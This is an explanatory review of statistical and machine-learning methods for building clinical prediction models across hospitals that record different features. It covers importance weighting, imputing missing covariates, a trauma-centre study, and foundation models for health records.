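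Zheng and colleagues object to an earlier method by Chang and others, which fills in a site's missing features using a relation learned elsewhere. They say the similarity it requires is hard to verify and often absent in practice.

### Heterogeneous Importance Weighting

Zheng and colleagues' method, Heterogeneous Importance Weighting (HIW), is for a target site that records every feature but has few patients. The other sites, called sources, each record only some of the features. In the blood sugar example, A could be the target and C a source, and HIW would use C's patients to help estimate A's coefficients on blood sugar and steroid dose.

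The first step is a projection, which fills in each source's missing features with linear combinations of the ones it has:

filled-in features = Gₖᵀ × (features recorded at site k)

The entries of the matrix Gₖ come from a weighted average of three sets of covariances: the target's own, an average over all the sites that recorded both features in a pair, and a set that assumes the features are uncorrelated. The weights are chosen by cross-validation. For C, the projection might set each patient's dose to 0.6 times the blood sugar reading, as at A.

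Those doses would be badly wrong. Zheng and colleagues don't require the projection to be accurate, because the next step limits the damage. If A's coefficients are 1 and 1, A's model says that tomorrow's reading at C should rise by 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 units for each unit today. It really rises by 0.2. HIW therefore gives each source patient a weight:

weight = (density of the patient's outcome if the target's coefficients held) ÷ (density of that outcome at the source)

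Both densities are conditional on the features that the source records. They are hard to estimate directly, so the method uses a classifier to estimate their ratio. It makes a preliminary estimate of the target's coefficients and uses it to generate an artificial outcome for each source patient, with random noise added. It then trains the classifier to distinguish artificial outcomes from real ones. For the best possible classifier, the odds that an outcome is artificial equal the ratio of the two densities, so they can serve as the weight. If the classifier gives a real patient's record a 75% chance of being artificial, the patient gets a weight of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. A 20% chance gives a weight of 0.25.

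These weights also depend on the outcome, so they can correct for a coefficient that differs between sites, which ordinary reweighting cannot do. But they rely on the preliminary estimate, so a source that differs greatly from the target mostly reproduces that estimate and adds little information.

HIW also discards source patients for whom the predictions of the target's model and the source's own model differ by more than a set limit. At C the two predictions differ by 1.4 for each unit of blood sugar, so a limit of 0.6 would keep only about a third of C's patients, those with readings close to average. Finally, HIW fits a weighted regression to the target's patients and the remaining source patients. An adaptive version, AHIW, first rescales each source's features so that the target's model fits the source's outcomes better.

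### Counting patients for each feature

The precision of the result varies by feature. For feature j, Zheng and colleagues define the effective sample size as

N_j = n₀ + N_j^dir + N_j^imp

Here n₀ is the number of target patients. N_j^dir counts the selected patients at sources that recorded the feature, and N_j^imp counts those for whom the projection filled it in. Each source's count is multiplied by the variance of the recorded or filled-in feature.

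Suppose the target has 200 patients. One source contributes 1,000 patients with recorded doses, and another contributes 1,000 whose doses the projection sets to 0.6 times blood sugar. If all recorded features have variance 1, the filled-in doses have variance 0.36. The effective sample size is then 200 + 1,000 + 360 = 1,560 for the dose and 2,200 for blood sugar.

The squared error of each coefficient shrinks in proportion to (1 + g) / N_j, where g reflects the error added by estimating the weights and choosing the patients. g grows as the sources become less like the target, up to a limit where the squared error shrinks about as fast as it would with the target's data alone. Poor sources therefore shouldn't do lasting harm, but this result is for large samples and doesn't rule out a small loss in any one case.

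The 360 is on the high side, though, because the second source's filled-in doses are always 0.6 times blood sugar. Its data can therefore be used to estimate only the combined effect, β + 0.6γ. If the true correlation is 0.6 and all 2,200 patients go into an ordinary regression, the second source lowers the variance of the blood sugar coefficient by 29% and leaves that of the dose coefficient unchanged. This doesn't contradict the formula, which describes how errors shrink as all the samples grow together, but N_j is not a count of equally useful patients.

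### How HIW performed

In the smaller of two simulations, the target had 20 records and five features, and each of ten sources had 70 records. The first feature was available in 720 records and the fifth in 90. Zheng and colleagues gave some sources coefficients close to the target's and doubled the coefficients at the rest. Both versions of HIW beat a regression on the target's data across the settings tested, and the first feature's coefficient was more accurate than the fifth's.

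A regression with five features and 20 records is easy to beat because its expected squared error is about 36% above the minimum, by the formula for linear regression. In the larger simulation, with 300 features and 150 target records, HIW beat the lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to zero) in most settings.

The real data came from the Genotype-Tissue Expression project, which measured gene activity in donated human tissue. Zheng and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene, HES5, from 153 others in two brain regions, the hippocampus and the caudate. They used 11 other brain tissues as sources, many of which lacked data on some of the genes. HIW had a lower average error than the lasso in both regions, even after they removed another 30% of the genes recorded in each source.

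The lasso is the right comparison for a site with local features, because it used all the target's features and only the target's data. But with only about 170 samples per tissue, it had fewer training samples than genes. The main results also leave out a pooled model restricted to shared genes, so they don't show how much of the gain came from keeping the genes that weren't shared.

### When the site that needs the model lacks the feature

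HIW can't produce a model for C because it requires the target to record every feature. Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates*, study the opposite case, in which the target population's data lack a feature that another population's data include. In their example, an American health survey records body mass index and habits but not genetic risk scores, while the UK Biobank records all of them. They aim to estimate the coefficients that a regression would give for the American population if the survey had collected the scores.

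Zhao and Wang assume that people with the same outcome and the same recorded features have the same distribution of the missing feature in both populations, though the distributions of outcomes and recorded features can differ. Under this assumption, one approach reweights the British participants so that their outcomes and recorded features match those of the Americans. Another uses the same variables to estimate the missing feature and its square for each American. The square is needed because a regression also depends on how much the feature varies. Zhao and Wang combine the two approaches, and their estimator converges on the right answer if either the weights or both sets of estimates are correct.

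This protects against a bad model of the weights or of the missing feature, but not against a failure of the assumption. The assumption fails in the blood sugar example. If all the variables are normally distributed, patients whose blood sugar is one unit above average both today and tomorrow have an average steroid dose 0.37 units above the mean at A and 0.59 below it at C. Even with the correct coefficients, C couldn't use the dose in predictions, because it couldn't look up a new patient's dose.

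C could instead type in the doses of 100 patients from its paper records. Zhao and Wang mention a 2025 method by Kluger and others that corrects imputed values with a small complete sample like this. With 100 doses, C could estimate its own relation of −0.8 with a standard error of about 0.06. If it takes β = γ = 1 from A and B, its coefficient on blood sugar is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, with the same standard error. Estimating it from the outcomes of 100 patients would give a standard error of about 0.12. A day or two of typing could therefore give C a more precise estimate than its first few hundred outcomes, provided that steroids affect patients at C as they do elsewhere.

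### Thirty trauma centres, with every feature

Eckert ran the most direct test in hospitals of training on the union of features. The study's first part, described earlier, added eICU patients to each trauma centre's records and kept only the shared features. The second part kept 29 shared features, 13 found only in eICU and 55 found only in the trauma registry, including the Injury Severity Score.

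Eckert estimated the trauma patients' missing eICU features from the most similar eICU patients. For the eICU patients' missing registry features, Eckert used the trauma centre's averages, because copying values from a few hundred trauma patients to 6,720 eICU patients would have repeated each trauma patient's values many times.

| Training patients | Features | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| The centre's own | All in the registry | 0.34 |
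| The centre's own | Shared | 0.27 |
| The centre's own and eICU's | Shared | 0.33 |
| The centre's own and eICU's | All from both sources | 0.32 |
| All the registry's centres of the same level | All in the registry | 0.40 |

The extra features did not improve the F1 score on average. The version with all features scored higher than the shared-feature version at 12 centres, lower at 17 and the same at the remaining one. When Eckert tuned the models for the AUROC, the version with all features did better, with an average of 0.74 against 0.71, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either version.

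The way Eckert filled in missing values may be part of the reason. Even at the largest centre, local patients made up only about 18% of the training data, and the other 82% of rows all had the same filled-in Injury Severity Score. Eckert found that filling in missing values generally weakened the link between the registry's features and death. The models also used a lasso penalty, which could easily drop a feature that varies in so few rows.

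The last row of the table suggests a simpler solution, which is to train on patients from other centres in the same registry. Their records had the same features, so Eckert had no missing columns to fill in. The model trained on them had the highest score at 16 of the 30 centres. Its average score was 0.06 above that of the next best model, which used each centre's own patients and all the registry's features. Eckert added this comparison only after the main results proved disappointing.

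### Reading records as events

Some models need no common table because they read a patient's record as a chronological list of events, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and test results. Developers first train a large network, a kind of foundation model, to predict the next event in many records, and then adapt it to particular tasks. A hospital with no steroid records contributes lists without steroid events, so the group doesn't have to drop those events from other hospitals' lists. The absence of steroid events is still ambiguous, like an empty cell in a table, because the patient may have received no steroids or the hospital may keep doses on paper.

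Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of this idea in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*. They took a network trained on 2.57 million patients at Stanford and applied it at SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. They predicted eight outcomes, including death, long stays and abnormal laboratory results. In every case, the last step was to fit a logistic regression to local outcomes, using the network's summary of each patient as input.

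| Model | Average AUROC, Toronto | Average AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford's network, unchanged | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford's network, trained further on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| The same type of network, trained only on local records | About 0.90 | About 0.85 |

Only the further-trained network beat the trees by a statistically significant margin. It also performed about as well as the local network, although the Stanford vocabulary lacked many local codes. It used 50.9% fewer coded events than the local network at Toronto and 30.9% fewer at Boston. Stanford's extra patients may have made up for the missing events, or the events may have mattered little.

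The shared network's clearest advantage was that it needed little local data. After further training on only 128 labelled patients, it matched the trees. With only 10% of Toronto's patients, or 40% of Boston's, it did about as well as a network trained from scratch on all of that hospital's patients. Local trees still had the best score for long stays at both hospitals. Long stays were by far the most common outcome, with 6,115 cases at Toronto and 12,215 at Boston, so the trees had many examples to learn from.

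### Networks trained on hundreds of health systems

More recent networks use far more data, but their tests have been weaker. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the records of 118 million patients, from a database that Epic compiles from 310 health systems. Each network simulates many possible futures for a patient. If 12 of 60 include a readmission, the predicted risk is 20%.

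For 30-day readmission, the largest network had an AUROC of 0.770, compared with 0.717 for the best model trained only for that task. *Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.799 for the network's successor.

The task-specific models in the 2025 study learned from the same pooled records as the network, with up to 5 million patients for each task. The network's better performance doesn't show how it would compare with a hospital's own model using all its features. Waxler and colleagues also split the data by patient, so the same health systems supplied both training and test patients. The study therefore can't show how well the network works at a new health system. Nagarathnam and colleagues ask for checks of local calibration and of performance in new settings.

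These networks still drop features, because their vocabularies keep what is common in the database as a whole rather than what every site records. The 2026 network includes a numeric laboratory test only if the database has at least 400,000 results for it, and a procedure only if it occurs at least 10,000 times. A test run at only one hospital, 20,000 times a year, would take 20 years to qualify. The cutoff removes under 1% of all laboratory results, but these may include the ones that matter most at a specialist hospital. The network now takes medication doses as input, so it could use A's steroid records, but its vital signs are limited to blood pressure, height, weight and body mass index.

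Other comparisons also depend heavily on the baseline. In *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* (2025), two foundation models predicted cancer three years ahead better than boosted trees using only diagnoses did one year ahead. When the trees also used medications, procedures and demographics, one foundation model only matched them, while the other still did better for many cancers. Both foundation models did better on one medical centre's data than on a national research dataset.

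*Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) reports a clearer lead for its largest network, which had an AUROC of 0.950 for acute coronary syndrome on American records, against 0.915 for the better of two boosted-tree models. However, the comparison covers a whole population, not individual hospitals.

In *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series*, Jagd, DeVries and Winther trained a network on several pooled intensive care datasets and adapted it to a new one. It predicted deaths better than models trained only on the new dataset, particularly when there were only around 10,000 samples. Some such networks do use a common format. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes one trained on 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China, after the researchers had harmonised the records.

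Hur and colleagues' text-based network remains the best evidence that pooling can help without a common feature list, because it beat networks that used each dataset's full records. But those datasets came from large intensive-care databases, and most hospitals have much less data. A group that can't move patient records can still train a network on events. MedTech Spectrum's *Federated AI models enable hospitals to train across decentralised patient records* reports that, for the three health systems Burkhart and colleagues studied, training without pooling the records kept most of the performance of central training.

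### Tables with any columns

Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, accept tables with whatever columns a site has. Their developers train a network on a huge number of artificial tables, each with its own features and rule linking them to an outcome. A hospital then gives the network data on past patients with known outcomes, together with data on new patients, and gets predictions for the new patients without fitting its own model.

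This lets A keep its steroid doses, because the network doesn't depend on a fixed list of features. But the network learns about A's patients only from the table A supplies. If A adds patients from C, their dose cells are still empty, and the network can still use the missing values to tell the two hospitals apart. A tabular foundation model is therefore mainly a way to get more out of a small local table. It could help a hospital that would otherwise give up its local features to train on other hospitals' patients. The hospital can check by comparing it with the pooled model on its own recent patients.
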